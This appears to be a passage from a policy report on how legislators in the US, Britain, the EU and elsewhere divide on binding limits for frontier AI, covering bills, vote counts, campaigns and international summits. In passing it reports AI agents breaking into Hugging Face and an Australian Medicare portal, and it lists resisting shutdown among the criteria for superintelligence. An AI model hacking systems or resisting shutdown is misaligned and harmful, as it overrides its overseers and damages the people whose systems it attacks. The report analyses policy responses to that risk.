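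| Senate safety bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; override state laws | Under negotiation in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and users liable for hacking by AI agents | Announced in October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new department is ready | In committee |

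Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced their bill in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit to testing by the Department of Energy and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying. A year later, they wrote to the leaders of Congress to press for a vote. They argued that recent break-ins by swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

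The two senators can work together without agreeing on how likely disaster is. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wants companies to pay for the damage their products do, and he regards talk of extinction as a way for them to avoid responsibility. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also rejected an exemption from competition law that would let AI companies work together. Without one, an agreement among companies to slow down could be illegal. Hawley is a promising partner for anyone who wants testing or liability, but he would probably oppose the industry coordination that Dario Amodei proposes.

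A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would extend the main federal law against hacking to AI agents. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack but failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy stressed that executives could face prison, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill gives companies a reason to be careful without creating a new agency, which should make it easier for conservatives to accept. But liability is enforced only after harm occurs, so it couldn't be enforced after human extinction.

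The sponsors of two AI shutdown bills agree on the idea but differ over who should make the decision. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that Lieu and Moran's bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. MeriTalk adds that the government could choose a milder response, such as slowing a system down, and that companies would have to report incidents and keep records for investigators. A bill from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would leave the decision to the company. His approach suits people who distrust federal power, but it relies on a company to shut down its own product while its rivals keep running theirs.

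On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes this as the Senate blocking the bill, but there was no vote, so the episode doesn't show how many senators support a kill switch. A narrower definition could also address Paul's complaint about scope.

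### Trading state laws for federal power

The most ambitious cross-party bills would give companies relief from state laws in exchange for federal power over dangerous models.

Senate negotiators were working on a version of this in September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were behind a revived safety bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The negotiators' draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and given Washington the power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The blocking power would be a binding limit, so Thune and Cruz, both senior Republicans, were at least discussing one.

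OpenAI was the most supportive company. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would end in the industry policing itself. Timing was also a problem, because the bill would override state laws as soon as it took effect, while the new federal power would protect people only if an official chose to use it. That official would work for a president who calls the danger a hoax. But the state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure, so someone who expects a more cautious president in 2029 could reasonably give them up for a permanent power to stop a dangerous model.

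In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, got further. In June they proposed federal rules that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess the companies. If a company's work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

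The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. No other cross-party bill in the House combines a power to stop training with a detailed system for deciding when to use it. The word "imminent" weakens the bill as a safeguard, because a model could be dangerous for months before anyone could prove that disaster was near.

The election then upset the bargain. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. For the companies, a floor removes most of the benefit of a federal law, because they would still have to follow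 the strictest states' laws. Democrats can pass the new version in the House on their own, but in the Senate they will need at least four Republicans, and the old version was probably better suited to getting them.

### A bill without Republicans

Bernie Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced the House bill a day later. Casar and fellow sponsors Yassamin Ansari and Ro Khanna are Democrats. Crowell & Moring's summary lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support, but every backer it names is either a Democrat or Sanders.

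The bill also covers more than its title suggests. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that companies could not modify or fine-tune those systems. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to break into secured computers and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents broke into secured computers in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover some existing models.

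Sanders and Casar's bill would create a new federal department with the power to halt an industry, and it offers Republicans nothing in return. The two may not be trying to win Republican votes yet, since a bill with no chance of passing can make a milder one look reasonable and give campaigners a text to rally round. Less sweeping bills can also lack Republican support. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes a risk management bill from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, that had no Republican sponsor.

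### Two similar state bills

California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had proposed a stronger bill a year earlier that would have required a shutdown capability and outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener left both requirements out of SB 53, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it.

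Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, was similar, with the same 10^26 threshold. It put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year and gave them the same 15 days to report an incident. It also required popular chatbots to have a child protection plan. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

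The letter called Fiefia's bill "unfixable," so he had no concessions to offer. The governor who vetoed Wiener's earlier bill was also from Wiener's party, but he objected to particular provisions, which Wiener could remove. Trump, a president of Fiefia's own party, objected to any such law in any form, and Republican state senators had more to lose by defying him than California's Democrats did. The two states differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that the letter decided the outcome, but the bills were so alike that their content is a poor explanation for the different results.

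In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect local primaries, so this hardly shows that Republican voters were rewarding him for the bill, but it does show that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI safety and still win the kind of election in which party loyalty usually matters most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a conference in December that he would bring the bill back. He also said that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. If other Republican state politicians agree, a federal override limited to catastrophic risk would meet less resistance than the 2025 moratorium did.

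### The session after the election

The outgoing Congress returned in November for its last weeks. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee with the broadest power over technology, had hoped it would pass AI legislation. Lieu expected at most a targeted measure. By 4 December neither chamber had passed a bill on frontier AI, and WPXI reported that there was still no consensus on the core ideas for one.

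In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop a measure from the defence bill that would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones.

Within weeks, leaders of both parties supported putting three chip bills into the defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry location tracking.
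- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing China's chip-making equipment.

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the package the last approval it needed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill itself. The coalition's members also have different motives. Republican critics of China want to keep the chips from a rival. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, uses the scandal to argue that technology billionaires cannot police themselves. Republican leaders had a further reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. This is an enacting coalition because its members have agreed on a text, but that text only restricts what China can buy and does not limit what American companies can train.

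On 9 November the Senate also voted 73 to 25, a majority of more than two thirds, to advance a bill on building permits that would protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. This bill, too, is only loosely related to catastrophic risk.

House members from both parties have set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. It cannot pass or block legislation, but sponsors who already know each other and have a bill drafted could save weeks after an incident.

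Democrats were less united about who should write the laws. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Cruz objected that taking AI away from existing committees made "no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some of the Democrats who will chair House committees lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Cruz did say he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress. Few Republican leaders have used the phrase "catastrophic risk" at all, though it is easy for Cruz to express this hope while a Republican president can veto any resulting bill.

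### The votes in 2027

Democrats have 56 seats in the new Senate. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that they have won 260 in the House. Two House seats remain undecided until runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Overriding a veto would take the votes of 30 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs. Early estimates of 250 Democratic seats had put that number at 40.

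The table assumes that everyone votes and every Democrat votes yes. The last column is a judgement based on the coalitions described above.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed | What could plausibly clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 | Incident reporting, a kill switch, outside audits, liability for reckless developers |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 | Chip export controls; perhaps incident reporting or a narrow kill switch |
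| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 30 of about 174 | The same |
| Approving a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 | A modest agreement, if the president asks for it |

An override would be harder in the Senate, where supporters would need the votes of a quarter of Republicans, compared with about one in six in the House.

Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune have each backed some AI legislation, but they can't be counted as the four Republican votes needed to end debate because they have backed different texts. Cruz and Thune took part in talks on overriding state laws that Hawley helped to protect. Kennedy wants companies to control the kill switch, while Hawley doesn't trust them to write the rules. A sponsor would do better to start with incident reporting, which is in both the FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran bill and wouldn't require anyone to give up much.

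It is reasonable to assume that every Democrat would vote for incident reporting, but much too optimistic to assume the same for a pause. Lieu himself says that slowing AI down isn't an option. If ten Democratic senators opposed a pause, its supporters would need 14 Republicans just to end debate, and no Republican senator has sponsored a pause yet. The same is true of a ban on superintelligence.

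Support is harder to predict for conditional limits, such as Wiblin's proposal to halt training until models are safe from Chinese theft. He includes protection against theft among the measures that might get 70 or more Senate votes, because nobody in Congress likes the present situation. That is true, but a Republican who hates the theft may prefer to pay for better security or punish China. A requirement to secure the models would probably win far more votes than a ban on training until they are secure.

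Overriding a veto is also harder for Republicans than voting for the original bill. They can support a bill when they expect the president to accept it, but to override his veto they have to oppose him publicly. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, after 109 House Republicans voted in the last days of 2020 to override his veto of the defence bill. A kill switch has far less support than that bill had.

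### Ways round a veto

The defence bill is the most useful alternative. Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for half a century, and its members have overridden a veto to keep it. Supporters of AI limits could add incident reporting, or money for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. But a few leaders and committee heads decide the final text, often in private, and in 2025 Nvidia needed to persuade only some of them. Supporters of pre-emption can use the same bill, so Democrats may have to make concessions to them to get anything through. Still, the bill is the most plausible way for a narrow safety rule to become law before 2029.

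Hearings need no Republican votes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models and decide to release them. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety results. Huang's testimony shows what a witness may concede under oath. A hearing cannot make a company stop, but the answers could give hesitant Republicans a reason to vote for a law.

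In 2023 Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI for senators and technology executives, and several bipartisan AI bills later failed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy contributed to the failures because neither the press nor the public understood why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Either explanation could be right, but open hearings would not have removed the Republicans' other objections.

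Democrats have the most control over confirmations, since 51 senators can reject a nominee and they have 56. They could reject anyone who would not commit to independent testing of frontier models. But the president can often fill a post with an acting official, and a nominee can make a promise and not keep it. Wiblin calls this the least significant of the options, and he is probably right.

### Would another incident change the count?

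Wiblin guesses that winning over Trump, or enough Republicans to override him, would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation. He imagines anything from an AI system that disrupts everyday services to one that causes a pandemic.

Those two shocks changed behaviour in Congress but didn't produce a law. In the week after the resignation, Solender found several new cross-party efforts and renewed attention to older bills. But the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not "smother" innovation, and he let the House leave for six weeks without acting. By 16 September, the window for action before the election had "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

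The Nvidia scandal is better evidence that a shock can change votes, since Republican leaders who had let Trump relax chip controls supported strict ones within a month. But supporters of the controls had advantages that supporters of a pause would lack. The bills were already written, the defence bill was about to come up, and the blame fell on a foreign rival. The cost was also low, because Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. An accident with an American model would implicate American companies, and limits on training would cost them a great deal.

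Solender's examples of laws that followed crises include the 2022 gun safety law, which Congress passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republicans voted for it in the Senate and 14 in the House. In 2027, that many Republican votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate but only about half of what supporters would need in the House. The law was also modest. It tightened background checks for young buyers but left out the assault weapons ban that many campaigners wanted most.

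## How have parliaments outside the United States divided?

British and Canadian politicians who want binding limits on AI come from most of the main parties. In Britain, their chief obstacle is the government rather than a rival party. The European Parliament divides by party when it votes on AI, but mainly over how much regulation European business can bear.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

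ControlAI is a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began writing to politicians in December 2024 to ask for meetings. At each meeting they explained why AI might cause human extinction and asked the politician to sign a short statement. They later asked signatories to speak in public or take action in Parliament.

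ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking for something their party already supported, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and its campaign had 125 signatories, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About half of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Ninety-three of the signatories sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the appointed House of Lords. This means roughly 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the Commons. The other 32 signatories belonged to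 devolved legislatures, which cannot regulate AI for the whole country.

lgonza calls this one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics. But lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and their own figures look less remarkable per member of staff. ControlAI signed up about 70 Westminster politicians a year with three advisers, or 23 per adviser. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, signed up about 45 a year with one or two, so somewhere between 22 and 45 each. Zero Hour had the easier subject, though, because Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when it started. Private briefings seem to be a good way to introduce politicians to an unfamiliar danger.

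The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI; Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary; and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the campaign there, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). In March, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for example if an AI system was likely to cause widespread disruption to critical infrastructure.

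Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, ControlAI drafted this bill too. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do, and would ban any AI able to seriously damage British security by making human authorities ineffective. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is fewer than the 93 who had signed the vaguer statement by May. Some may have disliked an outright ban, and others may not have seen the letter in time.

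Campaigners have mostly used arguments that suit both left and right. According to Pinsent Masons, Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", which was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The Labour peer Hunt argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that an arms race could lead governments to lose control of their own military systems, which no country wants. A Conservative can accept either argument without taking a left-wing view of technology companies.

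### Why the signatures did not produce a law

A British government with a majority can block a bill without a veto, because it decides how the Commons spends most of its time. Bills from other MPs share a few Fridays in each session, and most run out of time. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech to make the case for a new law but no guaranteed time to pass it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Ahead of the second reading scheduled for 13 November, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further.

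The government has also not produced the AI bill that Labour promised. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness complained that the consultation had been delayed and expected the bill to be very narrow, since ministers had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Keir Starmer left office without introducing the bill, and Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, had not acted on it by September. That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill.

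*Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives the campaign official weight, but its support is not entirely independent. Two of the members it lists as present, Sobel and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, backed the shutdown amendment. The committee can expect ministers to reply, but it cannot make them legislate.

ControlAI's briefings mostly reached people who don't set the government's programme. lgonza used official disclosures to count ministers' meetings on AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and found at least 530 with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI. Ministers would meet large companies anyway, so the count doesn't prove that lobbying stopped the bill. Serving ministers also have to support the government's position in public or resign. This may be why so many former ministers signed the September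 letter, although some could have changed their minds after leaving office.

The number of MPs was also small compared with the number who backed a successful campaign for a climate law. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began asking MPs to sign a motion for binding climate targets. The motion got 412 signatures, almost two thirds of the Commons, and the government announced its own bill 18 months after the campaign started. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, had also taken up the cause, which gave Labour a reason to act first. About 46 MPs cannot put that kind of pressure on a government. Public opinion is probably not the obstacle, since Britons were among the strongest supporters of safety-first rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

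Ministers have an argument on the merits too. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to halt a runaway AI system, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported. The government rejected the proposal because blocking access to a model in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. This is a strong objection to relying on a national ban to prevent extinction, but a weaker one to an emergency power over British data centres, which could at least stop an AI system running in one of them from attacking a hospital or the power grid.

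Conservatives disagree about whether to create a single AI regulator. Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, told the Lords in June that he opposed one and wanted existing regulators to balance shared principles against growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes, also a Conservative, has proposed one (Mondaq, *Digital Explainer*).

Burnham changed his position on the urgency of AI risk at the end of November. On the 27th a cyberattack disrupted the ministry that pays benefits and pensions. Two days later the government's AI Security Institute warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. On the 30th he told senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI tools had enabled the attack (Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026)).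 He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which described a "significant shift" by a prime minister who had come to office with domestic priorities.

The attack and the letter evidently moved Burnham more than the politicians' signatures had, though months of briefings may have made his new position easier to defend in Parliament. He still has not promised a law to stop or slow the training of a model. His government's cybersecurity bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He is looking to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, for an agreement on stronger safeguards.

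### The European Parliament's two votes

The European Union passed a law covering frontier AI without much of a campaign about extinction. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market, which is a binding limit on release. But these rules are a small part of a law that also covers police use of facial recognition, social scoring and consumers' right to complain, so members of the European Parliament could vote for it without having any view on catastrophic risk.

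*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes changes the Commission proposed in November 2025 to lighten the burden on companies. The final version, which the Parliament approved on 16 June 2026, postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and banned tools that make fake nude images of people. It did not postpone the separate duties on frontier models.

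The table compares the two votes. The 2024 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the 2026 figures come from its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Party group | AI Act, March 2024 | Delay law, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
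| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy in 2024; Patriots for Europe in 2026 (nationalist right) | 41–1–11 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right, formed after the 2024 vote) | – | 0–0–22 |
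| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| No group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

Competitiveness was the main cause of the split in 2026. The three groups furthest to the right supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions, and all three thought the law did too little to simplify the rules, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left complained of the opposite, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act at all. Most Greens voted for the law anyway, and both groups welcomed the ban on fake nudes. No group's reported reasons concerned extinction or loss of control.

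The groups on the right objected because they wanted a bigger reduction in regulation. At an earlier stage, the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* had called the compromise a "necessary but insufficient step". The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with only 23 abstentions. By June, the right could abstain without endangering a delay it broadly wanted.

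The two votes can't show that the same politicians changed their minds, because the 2024 election brought in many new members and the two laws differed. National loyalties also mattered. Among French members, 89% supported the AI Act but only 10% supported the delay. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that French liberals and Socialists broke with their groups, and that the nationalist Patriots also refused to support the delay. These parties disagree about most things, so their abstentions probably don't reflect a single French position on AI.

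No governing majority controls the European Parliament as a British government controls the Commons. The centre-right, centre-left, liberals and Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes for the delay, and a similar alliance could pass stricter rules for frontier AI against the opposition of the far right. But only the Commission can propose a law, and national governments also have to approve it. In 2026 the Commission and national governments were working to reduce the burden on companies.

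Coalition governments in European countries create a different obstacle. German coalition agreements normally commit the governing parties to vote together, so a Social Democrat cannot easily vote with the opposition to pass an AI bill. But a small party that cares about the issue could make an AI law a condition of joining a government. ControlAI has only just begun working in Germany, where the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves is the only supporter listed on the German version of its *Campaign Statement*.

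### Canada and Australia

Canadian politicians can oppose superintelligence with little harm to their own industry, because no Canadian company is close to building it. The same is largely true of Britain, where Google DeepMind is based but has an American owner. This makes cross-party support easier to assemble than in the United States, but also weaker evidence of what politicians would do if a ban threatened large employers or investment at home.

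Signatories to ControlAI's Canadian campaign want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, since a country without a frontier developer cannot achieve much with a ban of its own. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists three Liberal MPs (including the former ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault), four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators. Martin Champoux signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which campaigns for Quebec's independence. A whole party's support matters more than the same number of individual names, because its leaders can bargain with a government that lacks a majority.

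One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza credits these meetings with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The campaign has not led to a law. Canada's previous attempt to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, mainly addressed harm and bias from AI systems already in use. It died in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament before stepping down. The Canadian evidence consists of names and hearings, and no recorded vote shows how the parties divide on catastrophic risk.

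There is even less evidence from Australia. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports Bernie Sanders as saying that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's health care system. The breach affected a portal for Medicare, the public health insurer, and led to an inquiry. It gives Australian politicians a concrete local case, which British campaigners lacked when they began. But the inquiry may lead to better security for government websites, which members of every party could support without accepting any limit on frontier AI.

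## What have wider groups of governments agreed?

A national law cannot stop developers in other countries, as British ministers pointed out when they rejected an emergency power to halt AI systems. Since 2023, large groups of governments have agreed on several statements and one treaty about AI, but none limits the training or release of a frontier model. The statements that both the United States and China have endorsed are voluntary, and the treaty has not entered into force.

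### Four summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration, accepting that AI could pose a catastrophic risk to humanity, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The declaration imposed no duties on its signatories. A smaller group, which did not include China, made more specific plans the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that met to discuss working together on tests of new models.

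Catastrophic risk was still high on the agenda at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. This was the closest any of the summits came to a limit on training, but no government could enforce it, and a company could choose a lenient threshold. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement.

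France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. China and India signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security.

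The United States signed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, as did China, Russia and Iran. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the US signature noteworthy after its refusal to sign in Paris. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the Delhi text was easy to accept because it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research. MeriTalk lists seven "pillars" in the declaration. One is secure and trusted AI, and most of the others concern access, growth and skills. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped the summit would give middle powers more influence over AI, and that some left with mixed feelings.

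| Summit | Governments behind the main text | Notable refusals | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | The main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China | A main subject, with company promises |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | United States, Britain | A minor subject |
| Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at the close; 91 signatories later | None among the leading AI countries | A minor subject |

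The host sets much of a summit's agenda, and India cared more about wider access to AI than about restraint. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. But all four summits took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide to what governments would discuss now.

### A treaty that is not in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty cannot enter into force until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the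 Council of Europe. The EU is not a member but counts towards the five, so four more signatories must ratify.

Even in force, the convention would do little about catastrophic risk. It requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which covers most of the work of training a frontier model. Tests that could interfere with human rights are an exception, and a test whose agents break into other companies' systems might qualify. Governments must also consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each decides for itself.

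*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews with participants to explain how the exemptions came about. Negotiators had to choose between precise, demanding rules and a text that many countries could accept. Many EU governments preferred the more widely acceptable text because the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway, so a weaker treaty would change little at home.

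The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration did not want to act before it did. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a government opted out. The Americans, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, won an opt-in instead, so each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has promised other measures.

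The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it. China did not take part in the talks.

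The negotiators therefore weakened the convention's commitments considerably to get the United States to sign. Biden's government signed it, but the United States may never ratify it because Trump's government opposes international control of AI.

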